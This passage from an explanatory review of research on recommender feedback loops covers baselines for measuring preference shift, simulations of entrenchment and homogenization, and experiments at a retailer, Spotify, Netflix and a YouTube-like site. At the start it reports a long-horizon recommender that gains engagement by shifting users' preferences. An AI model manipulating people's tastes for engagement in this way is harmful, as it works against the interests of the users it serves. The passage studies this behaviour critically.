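The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. On the sum of the three measures, it did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon one. The penalized recommender's lead is unsurprising because it was trained on that sum. The paper calls the loss in engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

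Subtracting one column from another puts the long-horizon recommender 8.58 from the natural shift, the myopic one 3.70 and the penalized long-horizon one only 0.71. The penalized recommender's distance from initial preferences was −0.93, so $D$ isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The negative number means that users were picking items that suited their old tastes better than their current ones. The recommender that looked safest did so partly by serving people what they used to like, which is a questionable remedy for entrenchment. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing only for closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people static, and they combine the measures to avoid relying on any one of them.

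For these results, the researchers assumed they knew exactly how users change. When they instead trained recommenders against the learned network and tested them on the simulated users, the penalized long-horizon version scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network's estimate for the unpenalized one was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The network ranked the two correctly, but a company that relied on it would have greatly underestimated the unpenalized recommender's harm.

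The experiment shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. It doesn't show how recommenders affect people, since the researchers chose a setup in which a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting users and would learn to do it. The training data were also favourable, because half came from a recommender that showed an even spread of content 80% of the time, so the network was trained on many nearly random feeds. Most of a commercial platform's logs come from feeds that are far from random, though Pinterest's small share of unranked queries would help somewhat.

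### Problems with the baselines

A person's initial preferences are the easiest baseline to use, but measured against them, all growth looks suspect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change even when nobody manipulates them, often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. The baseline also fails to detect entrenchment, because a feed that stops a listener's preferences from ever changing would get a perfect score.

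Comparing people's preferences with their earlier ones does suit those who want to stay as they are. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their innate preferences don't change too much. But if such a user's taste is the same in December as it was in January, the comparison can't show whether the feed did nothing or she successfully resisted it.

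The inaction policy avoids these problems in theory. In Bob's case, the model includes an action called doing nothing. It is harder to say what inaction would be for a music service, which might show a search box, list every song in alphabetical order or not exist. Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default even in their clickbait example. They chose ordinary news because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They think designers should be especially cautious about influence in settings where inaction is hard to define.

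Even with a clear definition, a year without recommenders may be impossible to observe when nearly everyone uses one. An experimenter could switch off one listener's feed, but her friends would still send her songs from their own feeds, and she could open a rival app. The experiment would measure the effect of removing her feed while other people kept theirs. Switching off everyone's might have a very different effect, and no single company could do it.

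A company could test a random recommender on a small share of its users. But random recommendations also influence people, because they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. The 2022 simulation spread content evenly around the circle. If two-thirds of a real catalogue were metal, a random feed might strongly entrench a metal fan's taste, and the actual recommender would look harmless by comparison.

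Even if natural drift could be measured perfectly, it would still include the influence of advertisers, bad friends and bad luck. Suppose a man's brother-in-law would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, but a news feed prevents it. By the formal definition, the news feed influences him, just as the music feed influences the metal fan. If a company penalized the news feed for changing his natural course, the penalty would push the feed toward letting him become a conspiracy theorist.

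Carroll and colleagues tried natural preferences as a training objective and found a related problem. Scoring a system by the preferences people would have had anyway doesn't reward it for helping them form better ones, and it doesn't rule out harmful influence. Derek would naturally have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the highest-scoring policy still makes him one, and he still hates it. They also considered forbidding any departure from the natural course, but in most of their examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. A therapy chatbot under this rule would be useless, since people go to therapy to change.

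### Baselines for homogenization and dependence

Whether a recommender makes people alike depends on the baseline in much the same way. Suppose that two randomly chosen customers of a shop have 20% of their purchases in common in January and 35% in December. Compared with January, their purchases have converged by 15 points. If a craze for one brand of lamp would have taken the overlap to 30% with no recommender, the recommender is responsible for only 5 of them. And if the shop would otherwise have shown everyone a bestseller list, which would have taken the overlap to 45%, the recommender kept customers 10 points more varied than they would have been. (Simulations can also use an ideal recommender that already knows everyone's tastes, which no real shop has.)

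The distance formula in the 2022 paper is not much use for measuring a loss of variety across a group, because it scores users one at a time. If a million listeners each moved a barely detectable distance towards the same band, the group's tastes would become less varied, but no individual's change would look suspicious. Using the natural baseline can also penalise variety. The simulated users mostly drifted towards 80° with random recommendations, so a recommender that kept them scattered around the circle would have been further from the supposedly safe shift.

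For dependence, we usually compare what someone can do, not what she likes. Suppose a student scores 60 on a writing test without help, uses a chatbot for a year, and scores 60 again. Compared with her initial ability, she has lost nothing. But if she would have reached 75 by writing her own essays that year, her score is 15 points lower because of the chatbot. Comparison with initial ability can also suggest a loss that the chatbot didn't cause. An elderly man's score might fall from 70 to 60 over a year in which he uses a chatbot, when it would have fallen just as far without one.

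The random baseline has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, because nobody would otherwise use an assistant that gives random answers. The student might instead have used a search engine, asked a friend or struggled on alone, and each would have left her with different skills. "No chatbot" is also ambiguous. If the service goes down tonight, she has to finish her essay with the skills and habits she has now. If she had never used it, she might have found a study group by now, and she would have had a year's practice at writing. The first comparison measures how much she relies on the chatbot, and the second measures how using it has changed her.

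## What do models of the recommender feedback loop show?

A researcher can simulate the same year twice, once with a recommender and once without, and she knows the simulated people's tastes exactly because she sets them. This solves the problem of the missing baseline, but she has to decide how these people behave, and above all whether clicking on something changes how much they like it. Some researchers assume it can, while others fix everyone's tastes at the start, so that only behaviour can change.

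### Models in which a click changes liking

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a single user whose liking can change. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be her interest in item $a$ at step $t$. A large positive value means that she is very interested in it, and a large negative value means that she dislikes it. The distance between her current interests and her initial ones is

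$$\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \left(\sum_a (\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a))^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Jiang and colleagues call her interests weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \infty,$$

and strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \infty.$$

Under weak degeneracy, a user's interests eventually move further from their starting point than any given limit, but they may keep coming back. Degeneracy is strong if they eventually stay beyond any given limit.

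Two theorems give conditions under which this happens to an item that the recommender shows again and again. Write $\Delta$ for the change in her interest after one showing. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy only requires a threshold $\mu_\circ$ such that

$$P(\Delta > 0 \mid \mu) > 0 \text{ for all } \mu \geq \mu_\circ, \qquad P(\Delta < 0 \mid \mu) > 0 \text{ for all } \mu \leq \mu_\circ.$$

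In words, interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single change is larger than some fixed size and there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \mu] > \epsilon \text{ for sufficiently high } \mu, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \mu] < -\epsilon \text{ for sufficiently low } \mu.$$

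So someone who already loves the item comes to love it more on average, and someone who hates it comes to hate it more.

Weak degeneracy is very easy to meet. A listener's interest in jazz would be weakly degenerate if it went up or down by one point with each toss of a coin, even though nothing would be reinforcing it. Strong degeneracy is closer to the kind of entrenchment in which a taste intensifies. Neither definition can detect a feed that keeps a listener's taste the same, because both measure change from initial tastes.

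Jiang and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 items, in which a recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. She clicked on an item with probability $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which is 50% when her interest is 0 and 73% when it is 1. A click raised her interest in the item by a small amount $\delta$, and ignoring the item lowered it by $\delta$. On average, then, her interest changed by $\delta(2\phi(\mu) - 1)$ per showing. With $\delta = 0.01$, this is about +0.005 if her interest is 1 and −0.005 if it is −1, so mild likes and mild dislikes both tend to grow. (The researchers drew each item's $\delta$ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click made her like the item less. The paper claims that her interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but for these items the formula pulls it back towards zero.)

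They compared five ways of choosing what to show. From the fastest degeneration to the slowest, these were:

1. Optimal Oracle, which shows the items with the highest $\delta$;
2. Oracle, which shows the items that currently interest the user most, using her exact interests;
3. Thompson sampling, which estimates click rates from past clicks and adds more randomness where the estimates are uncertain;
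4. upper confidence bound (UCB), which favors items it has rarely shown and starts with those it has never shown;
5. Random, which shows any five items.

With every method except Random, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

Accurate prediction speeds up degeneration. The Oracle fills every slot with something the user already likes, so she probably clicks on it and comes to like it more, which makes it more likely to appear again. A less accurate system fills some slots with items she ignores, so it reinforces her interests more slowly.

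In the simulation, exploring a little by adding random noise to the Oracle's rankings made the user's interests degenerate faster than not exploring at all. Suppose the Oracle has one slot to fill for a listener whose interest in ambient starts at 0.9 and grows slowly. Her interest in metal starts at 0.5 but would grow five times as fast. Without noise, the Oracle plays ambient forever. With a little noise, it occasionally plays metal, which overtakes ambient and stays on top. More noise slowed degeneration down again, because more of the recommendations went to items that interested the user less.

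Adding new items worked better for some methods. In a catalogue of fixed size, at least one item must appear infinitely often, but a growing catalogue makes it possible to limit how often each item appears. Random and UCB stopped degenerating when the catalogue grew with the square root of time, and Thompson sampling stopped when it grew in proportion to time, but the two Oracles never stopped degenerating.

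### Models in which only behaviour changes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) fix every user's tastes at the start. Each user picks one item per round and never picks the same one twice. She multiplies how much she expects to like each item by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its place in the recommended list, and picks the item with the highest result. She therefore has to expect to like the tenth item more than six times as much as the top item to pick it instead. This means the recommender can greatly change her choices while her tastes stay the same.

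To see whether two users have become alike, Chaney and colleagues take the sets of items they have consumed, $D_u$ and $D_v$, and calculate the Jaccard index:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}.$$

If two listeners have each heard ten songs, five of them in common, they have heard fifteen different songs between them, so the index is 5/15, or about 0.33. Some overlap is desirable, since two metal fans should probably hear some of the same records. The researchers therefore compared each pair's index with what it would be under an ideal recommender, which ranks items by how much each user would really like them. An index above that level means the users' listening overlaps more than their tastes would explain.

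In one version, the researchers trained each algorithm once, after 50 rounds, and observed users for another 50. Users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. In the other version, the researchers started training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. Every algorithm except random recommendation made users more alike than under ideal recommendations, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility, the value users got from their items. This happened both among users the algorithm classed as similar and among users paired at random. A simple popularity ranking had the largest effect among random pairs.

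The algorithms in this comparison differ in more than how often they are retrained. An algorithm trained once can only recommend items that existed when it was trained. Since nobody picks the same item twice, it gradually runs out of good suggestions, which may partly explain why users became less alike again.

The losses were uneven, and users who got less utility than they would have under ideal recommendations generally resembled their nearest neighbour more closely. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may be worst affected, because a simplified model of everyone's preferences describes them badly. The link between lower utility and greater similarity is a correlation, however, and a bad description of someone's tastes could produce both.

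If tastes stay fixed, a shop's customers could all start buying the same lamp while each still prefers a different one. If the shop then switched to a better recommender, their new purchases should diverge again. But if buying the lamp had changed their tastes, as a click does in Jiang's model, they might keep choosing similar lamps even with the better recommender. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, which also fixes tastes, recommenders based on past behaviour mainly changed how much users differed from one another and had little effect on the range of what any one user chose.

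### Is the feedback loop to blame?

Karl Krauth, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan went back to Chaney's simulated world in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, the 2022 paper with the two film viewers whose recommender mistakes them both for drama fans. They point out that an algorithm can make people alike for reasons unrelated to the loop. To isolate the loop's effect, they train the same algorithm twice, once on ratings of items it recommended and once on ratings of items drawn at random. Both versions then make recommendations. If $\mathcal{M}$ is any measure of the outcome, the effect of the loop is

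$$\mathcal{M}(R_t) - \mathcal{M}(\hat{R}_t),$$

where $R_t$ are the ratings that result from the version trained on its own recommendations and $\hat{R}_t$ those from the version trained on random data.

They also propose a correction called causal adjustment for feedback loops, or CAFL, which gives some ratings more weight in training than others. At its core, each rating gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{the system recommends this item} \mid \text{its previous estimate of the user's tastes})}.$$

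Suppose the system recommends a drama to a viewer 90% of the time and a science fiction film 10%. A rating of the science fiction film then counts nine times as much as a rating of the drama, roughly as if both had been equally likely to appear. If a platform never recommends the same film twice, the probability of recommending a film the viewer has already seen is zero, so the weight would be infinite. CAFL avoids this by using ratings from other time steps. That works only if people's responses stay the same over time, although Krauth and colleagues describe how to extend the method to changing tastes.

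The simulations kept users' true tastes fixed. In the one based on film ratings from the website MovieLens, the loop made recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced the effect. In Chaney's simulation, which researchers had used to show that feedback loops homogenize people, the loop seems to have kept them slightly more different. The algorithm trained on random data gave users more similar recommendations than the one trained on its own output, and CAFL also increased similarity.

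Krauth and colleagues suspect that the amount of data and the algorithm's inductive bias (the kinds of patterns it tends to find) can matter more than the feedback loop. They tested matrix factorization, which describes each user with a short list of numbers. Users with similar lists will get similar recommendations, wherever the data came from.

This doesn't overturn Chaney's results, because Krauth and colleagues used one algorithm and measured what the system recommended rather than what users consumed. Like Chaney, they measured similarity relative to an ideal recommender, but they asked how much of that similarity the loop causes, not whether users end up more alike than their tastes would explain. Still, similarity that grows with every round of retraining isn't enough to show that the loop is the cause, since every round also brings more data.

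### More even baskets, fewer different products

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping, starting from the Amazon purchase records of 2,191 people. The model tracks what shoppers buy and has no separate variable for what they like. For each purchase, a shopper follows the recommender with probability $\eta$, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses for herself. The researchers varied $\eta$ from 0 to 1 and tested seven recommenders, retraining each one every simulated month.

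They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as they become concentrated. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individual diversity increased. For most recommenders, the coefficient for the whole population rose, so collective diversity decreased. The largest decrease, 28%, occurred with LightGCN. With NeuMF, collective diversity fell at first but returned to about its original level at full adoption.

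The increase in individual diversity is less meaningful than it sounds, because the individual coefficient covers only items the shopper has bought. A shopper who has bought coffee eight times, one lamp and one phone case has a coefficient of about 0.47. Someone who has bought coffee five times and five lamps has a coefficient of 0 and counts as more diverse, although she has bought fewer kinds of thing. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the increase came mainly from repeat purchases of a few already popular items. It occurred among medium and heavy buyers, while the lightest buyers hardly changed.

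In this simulation, the feedback loop made shoppers more or less alike depending on the recommender. LightGCN ended up recommending only the twenty most popular items, and raised the average Jaccard index between shoppers, a measure of their similarity, by as much as 110%. NeuMF lowered it by as much as 33%.

The result also depends on how people choose without a recommender. In this model, 40% of the items a shopper considers on her own are globally popular, 40% are things she has bought often, and 20% are new to her. A recommender can easily diversify the purchases of a shopper who mostly chooses between bestsellers and her usual items. Her score for each item depends on its popularity, its rarity and random noise, but not on her own tastes. Barlacchi and colleagues call this a structured null model, more realistic than a plain popularity ranking but less arbitrary than random choice.

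In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual diversity fell over time at any fixed adoption rate. This is compatible with the rise in individual diversity, because whether a recommender appears to increase or reduce diversity depends on the baseline. Suppose one shopper ignores recommendations and her Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over two years, while another follows them all and hers rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A higher coefficient means less diverse purchases, so the second shopper's purchases end up more diverse than the first's but less diverse than her own were at the start.

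### Do people take what the feed offers?

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, looked at which group moves when two groups converge. They used a million MovieLens ratings, about three-quarters of them by men, and ran 20 rounds in which a recommender offered films, simulated users accepted some, and the system retrained. For each group, they calculated the share of its films in each of 18 genres. They then measured how far the men's shares $G_M$ were from the women's shares $G_F$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

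$$D(G_M \,\|\, G_F) = \sum_g G_M(g) \log \frac{G_M(g)}{G_F(g)},$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. It fell sharply with all three recommenders. The women's recorded tastes also moved further from where they had started than the men's did. They moved towards the original average of the whole population, which the men's ratings dominated, while the men's moved slightly away from it.

Mansoury and colleagues say they measured a change in how the system represents users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves. A simulated user's chance of accepting a film depends only on its place in the list, according to $e^{\alpha \times \text{rank}}$ with a negative $\alpha$. A woman who hates action films is therefore as likely to accept one as any other film at the same rank, and the system then counts her acceptance as evidence that she likes them. If users could reject films they disliked, the convergence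 would probably be weaker.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) show in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that this assumption can even reverse a result. They wanted to explain why automated accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations reach increasingly extreme videos, although recommendations don't seem to be the main way real viewers find extreme videos. Their model has 600 users with fixed political tastes and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offers each user 20 videos that similar users have watched.

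When simulated users picked at random from the list, extreme videos gradually became more common. For a simulated user who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they never watched the extreme topics more than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. By the paper's definition, the recommender was de-amplifying extreme content in this case, even though it worked the same way in both.

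The result depended on how niche a topic was rather than on its politics, so the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model something like an existence proof. It shows that a simple mechanism could produce both findings, but not that YouTube works this way. Because the model treats tastes as fixed, it also can't be used to test whether watching a far-right video makes the next one more appealing.

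### How a click is assumed to change liking

For models in which liking can change, the rule for how it changes does most of the work. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider a simple rule for an item that the system keeps showing:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1 + k)\mu_t + b.$$

If $k$ is positive, interest grows exponentially, except from one exact starting point. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$. Suppose $b = 0$ and a listener's interest in a band starts at 1. With $k = 0.01$, her interest after 500 showings is about 145. With $k = -0.01$, she gets bored and her interest falls below 0.01. The same feed can greatly increase her interest or nearly eliminate it, depending on a difference of 0.02 in a number the researcher chooses.

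Models with different rules for how preferences change show different dangers. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) assumes that people's preferences shift towards what they are recommended. Its recommender wrongly treats preferences as fixed, but under some conditions it still learns what the population likes. It can polarize users when it explores less and relies more on what it has already learned. The paper's review of earlier work describes a similar finding by Rossi and colleagues, who modeled news readers and found that less randomness made recommendations more effective and opinions more polarized.

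These results conflict with Jiang's finding that a little randomness can speed up the feedback loop, probably because the models differ in what there is to discover. Rossi's model has only two kinds of content, on opposite sides of an issue. In Jiang's model, some items reinforce interest much faster than others, and random exploration helps the system find them.

The review by Lankireddy and colleagues also describes a model by Dean and Morgenstern with biased assimilation, in which people move towards recommendations that fit their views and reject those that don't. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), opinions can change, and the assumed rule pushes users to extremes. The paper proposes a common remedy, which is for platforms to occasionally recommend content that differs from a user's current opinion. If people reject such content, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the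 remedy may do little, and it could make matters worse if the rejection hardens their views.

A recommender may not have much power over people's opinions, even when those opinions can change. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) found that content with many of the stances they tried did not change opinions, and that some starting distributions of opinion were more prone to polarization than others. The same recommender might therefore have different effects on a platform with mostly moderate users than on one that is already divided.

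Most of these models also assume a fixed set of users. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that earlier work on changing preferences typically takes engagement as given. It instead models majority and niche users whose probability of arriving can vary over time. A population can change because of who turns up, as in the news site simulated by Krueger and colleagues.

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome, and it can expose bad inferences, such as inferring a change in taste from a change in purchases. It can't show how common or how large the outcome is on real platforms. Comparing simulations doesn't settle this either, because their designs vary so much. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that this variety and poor reporting of methods make their results hard to interpret, generalize and replicate. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance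 in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in practice.

Agreement between simulations is weak evidence too if they share an assumption. Ten models in which clicking increases liking will tend to show that feeds intensify tastes, however real people behave. Checking the assumption would require measuring how much people like something separately from how often they click on it. Jiang and colleagues list as a main limitation of their work that nobody observes a user's interests directly, so any study of real degeneration would need a good proxy for them.

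## What has been measured on real users of recommenders?

A company can find out how its recommender affects people's choices by giving it to a random group of users and giving the others a different recommender, or none. The groups will be alike on average at the start, so if they later buy or play different things, the recommender is probably the reason. We learn less from these experiments about what people like, because most record only behaviour.

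### A shop with and without recommendations

In August 2013, one of the top five retailers in North America tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. A random tenth of visitors saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item. Another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought the item, and a control group saw no panel. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed the results for 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products.

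Both panels made the shop's sales more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar sorted the products into narrow categories, such as speakers or desktop computers. In the control group, the best-selling category accounted for 2.2% of purchases and the top five for 10.0%. With the purchase-based panel, these shares were 5.6% and 14.5%. The Gini coefficient for the whole shop was also higher with either panel than with none.

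Individual shoppers didn't clearly buy a narrower range of products, and there were signs that they explored more. On average, each of the top five categories shared buyers with about 36 other categories in the control group and about 52 in the group shown the purchase-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the panel helped people find new kinds of product, but that similar people found the same ones. The evidence on individuals is weak, though, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and most of them bought a single item, which left little variety to measure.

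Sales of niche products rose with both panels, but sales of popular products rose by more. A company that makes unusual lamps could have sold more of them and still lost market share. So customers seem to have become more alike mainly by buying additional popular products, not by giving up niche ones.

### Podcasts chosen for each listener

Holtz and colleagues' two-week experiment on Spotify podcasts in April and May 2019 seems to contradict the shop's results. Personalized recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied and different listeners' podcasts less alike, compared with a list of podcasts popular in the listener's demographic group.

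Both groups saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. Personalizing the shelf increased the number of podcast streams by 28.90%, mostly because more people tried a podcast at all. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of one person's listening with the Shannon entropy,

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of her streams in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. The entropy is 0 if she plays only one category and about 0.69 if she divides her listening equally between two.

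The 11.51% fall in this measure covers only people who played a podcast, so Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have played one whichever list they were shown. For them, personalization lowered the entropy by 0.070, about a tenth of the difference between playing one category and playing two equally. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that age, gender and time on Spotify account for all the relevant differences between listeners.

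The result reverses when everyone in the experiment is included. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of 0, and personalization led many such people to start listening, so average entropy rose by 21.16%. Whether personalization narrowed people's listening therefore depends partly on whether going from no podcasts to a few in more than one genre counts as broadening.

Personalization also changed what people played from other parts of the app, such as the search page, where both groups saw the same things. Podcast streams from those parts rose by 10.47%, and their entropy was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect preferences. But the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast, so someone who enjoyed a first episode might have had to search for the second. She might have done so because she now knew the show existed,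 without any change in her preferences.

After the experiment, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalized recommendations had little lasting effect on people's listening. But Spotify gave the personalized shelf to everyone in late May, which would also have helped the control group catch up.

### Why the two experiments disagree

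The most obvious difference is the baseline. The shop's control group saw no recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of having a recommender at all. Spotify's control group saw a list of shows that were popular with people of the same age, gender and country. Such a list pushes people towards the same few shows, so personalized recommendations could easily make listeners' choices less alike by comparison.

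Holtz and colleagues suggest that the measures also matter, since most earlier research looked at how sales were divided among products, while they looked at kinds of content. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also calculated a Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts and found that personalization lowered it from 0.692 to 0.642. Lee and Hosanagar used the same kind of measure and found an increase.

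The algorithms were also very different. The shop used basic collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers viewed or bought and so has trouble recommending products with few buyers. Spotify used a neural network that predicted which podcasts a person would follow from their music listening and demographic information. This may have let it recommend a folk fan an obscure podcast that hardly any folk fans had played.

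The two experiments may not disagree about individual diversity, because the shop's results were too uncertain to rule out a small narrowing. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment on a news website by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalization narrowed what individuals read. As on Spotify, the effect spread to parts of the site that weren't personalized.

### A better recommender at Netflix

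Recommenders have improved a lot since 2013, and a much larger experiment suggests that further improvements can make consumption less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start. The other subscribers got every improvement Netflix made during those 60 days, none of which specifically aimed to promote less popular titles.

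The improved recommender shifted viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Most of that viewing went to the rest of the more popular half, and the less popular half hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues think the old recommender was already good at finding people who would like a hit, while the least popular titles had too few viewers for even the improved recommender to learn much about them.

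They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2,$$

where $s_j$ is title $j$'s share of all plays. This is the probability that two plays picked at random are of the same title. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. If two random plays originally had a 1 in 100 chance of matching, the chance would now be 0.988 in 100.

The number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. This doesn't mean that individual tastes broadened, since someone who watches eleven crime dramas instead of ten has also played more titles. The total number of positive ratings rose by 0.57%, but the share of played titles that received one fell slightly. The share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. Aridor and colleagues call this greater reliance on recommendations, but the suggestions may just have been better,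 and the increase doesn't show that anyone would find it harder to choose a film without them.

All six researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in a finding that its recommender spreads viewing more widely. They also compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, and both could make people more alike than browsing an alphabetical list would.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to compare Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. It estimates that recommending whatever is popular would reduce engagement by 12%, and that matrix factorization, a once-standard method, would reduce it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and add hardly any diversity. These estimates support the idea that cruder recommenders homogenize viewing more, but they depend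 on the model correctly predicting how people would choose from feeds that Netflix didn't show them.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people for their political opinions before and after using a recommender, which none of the experiments above did. They built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, with roughly 2,500 people each, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. One group got two recommendations that agreed with the video just watched and two that disagreed, while the other got three that agreed and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives always started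 with a video from their own side, while moderates could start with one from either side.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced group, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the videos offered would have produced a difference of about 12 points, but people in both groups favored their own side.

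In most comparisons, the slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on people's views on the issue, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 further to the right than those who got balanced ones, as if 12% of them had moved one step to the right on every five-point question. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right. For moderates, being assigned a liberal or conservative first video sometimes mattered more than the recommendations that followed.

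In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos and couldn't choose their own. The videos either became more extreme or stayed about as extreme as they were at the start. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, Liu and colleagues found only minimal changes in attitudes.

Liu and colleagues designed these experiments to study polarization, but comparing the slanted group with the balanced one could also have revealed entrenchment. If the balanced recommendations had softened people's views and the slanted ones had not, the two groups would have ended up with different opinions, but they mostly didn't. The experiments could still have missed people becoming more set in opinions they already held.

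The obvious limitation is that people spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues point out that this is long for such research, since the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the past decade was 101 seconds. But it is very short compared with years of daily use, and they say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges could get people to watch more balanced news, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

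With slanted recommendations, moderates who began with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site in one of the shorter experiments, and those who began with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less in another. Liu and colleagues suspect that these "moderates" actually leaned liberal. If so, training a system on watch time would reward narrowing recommendations towards what these people already liked, but discourage narrowing them in the other direction.

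### Years of records without a control group

Researchers who want to follow people for longer have mostly had to use existing records, which have no control group. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) describes a 2014 study of MovieLens, the University of Minnesota's film recommendation site. In that study, Nguyen and colleagues found that the films users were exposed to became slightly less diverse over time, but diversity fell less among people who followed the recommendations than among people who didn't.

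The first group's range of films shrank, but the second group suggests that this would have happened anyway, perhaps because people had worked out what they liked, and that the recommendations may have slowed it down. Alternatively, people who enjoy variety may be more willing to follow recommendations. Rystrøm passes on another objection, that the comparison covered very active and very inactive users but left out those in between.

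In research on Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Holtz and colleagues, people listened to more diverse music when they chose it themselves than when the algorithm chose it. Those whose listening became more diverse over time did so by moving away from the algorithm's choices.

This could mean the algorithm was narrowing people's tastes, but there are other explanations. A listener might let the algorithm play familiar ambient music while she works and search for music herself when she wants something new. If she becomes curious about jazz, she will probably search more, so her taste could change before she moves away from the algorithm. Even then, she might be searching because the algorithm kept offering her ambient music.

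Anderson and colleagues also found that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying for it. If diversity makes them stay, a feed trained to keep subscribers for years could do better by broadening their tastes than by narrowing them. But the people who love music most may both explore more and stay longer. In that case, pushing variety on everyone else would not make them stay longer.

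### How hard is it to show that your taste has changed?

A listener who no longer likes ambient music may have to skip a lot of it before her feed changes. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure of this effort, called Barrier-to-Exit, in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) and tested it on MovieLens. Rystrøm applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to see whether changing one's taste had become harder.

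The measure starts with a score for how much interest someone's ratings show in a category, such as thrillers. In period $t$, her score for category $i$ is

$$c_t^i = \sum_j m_{tj}^i\, r_{tj},$$

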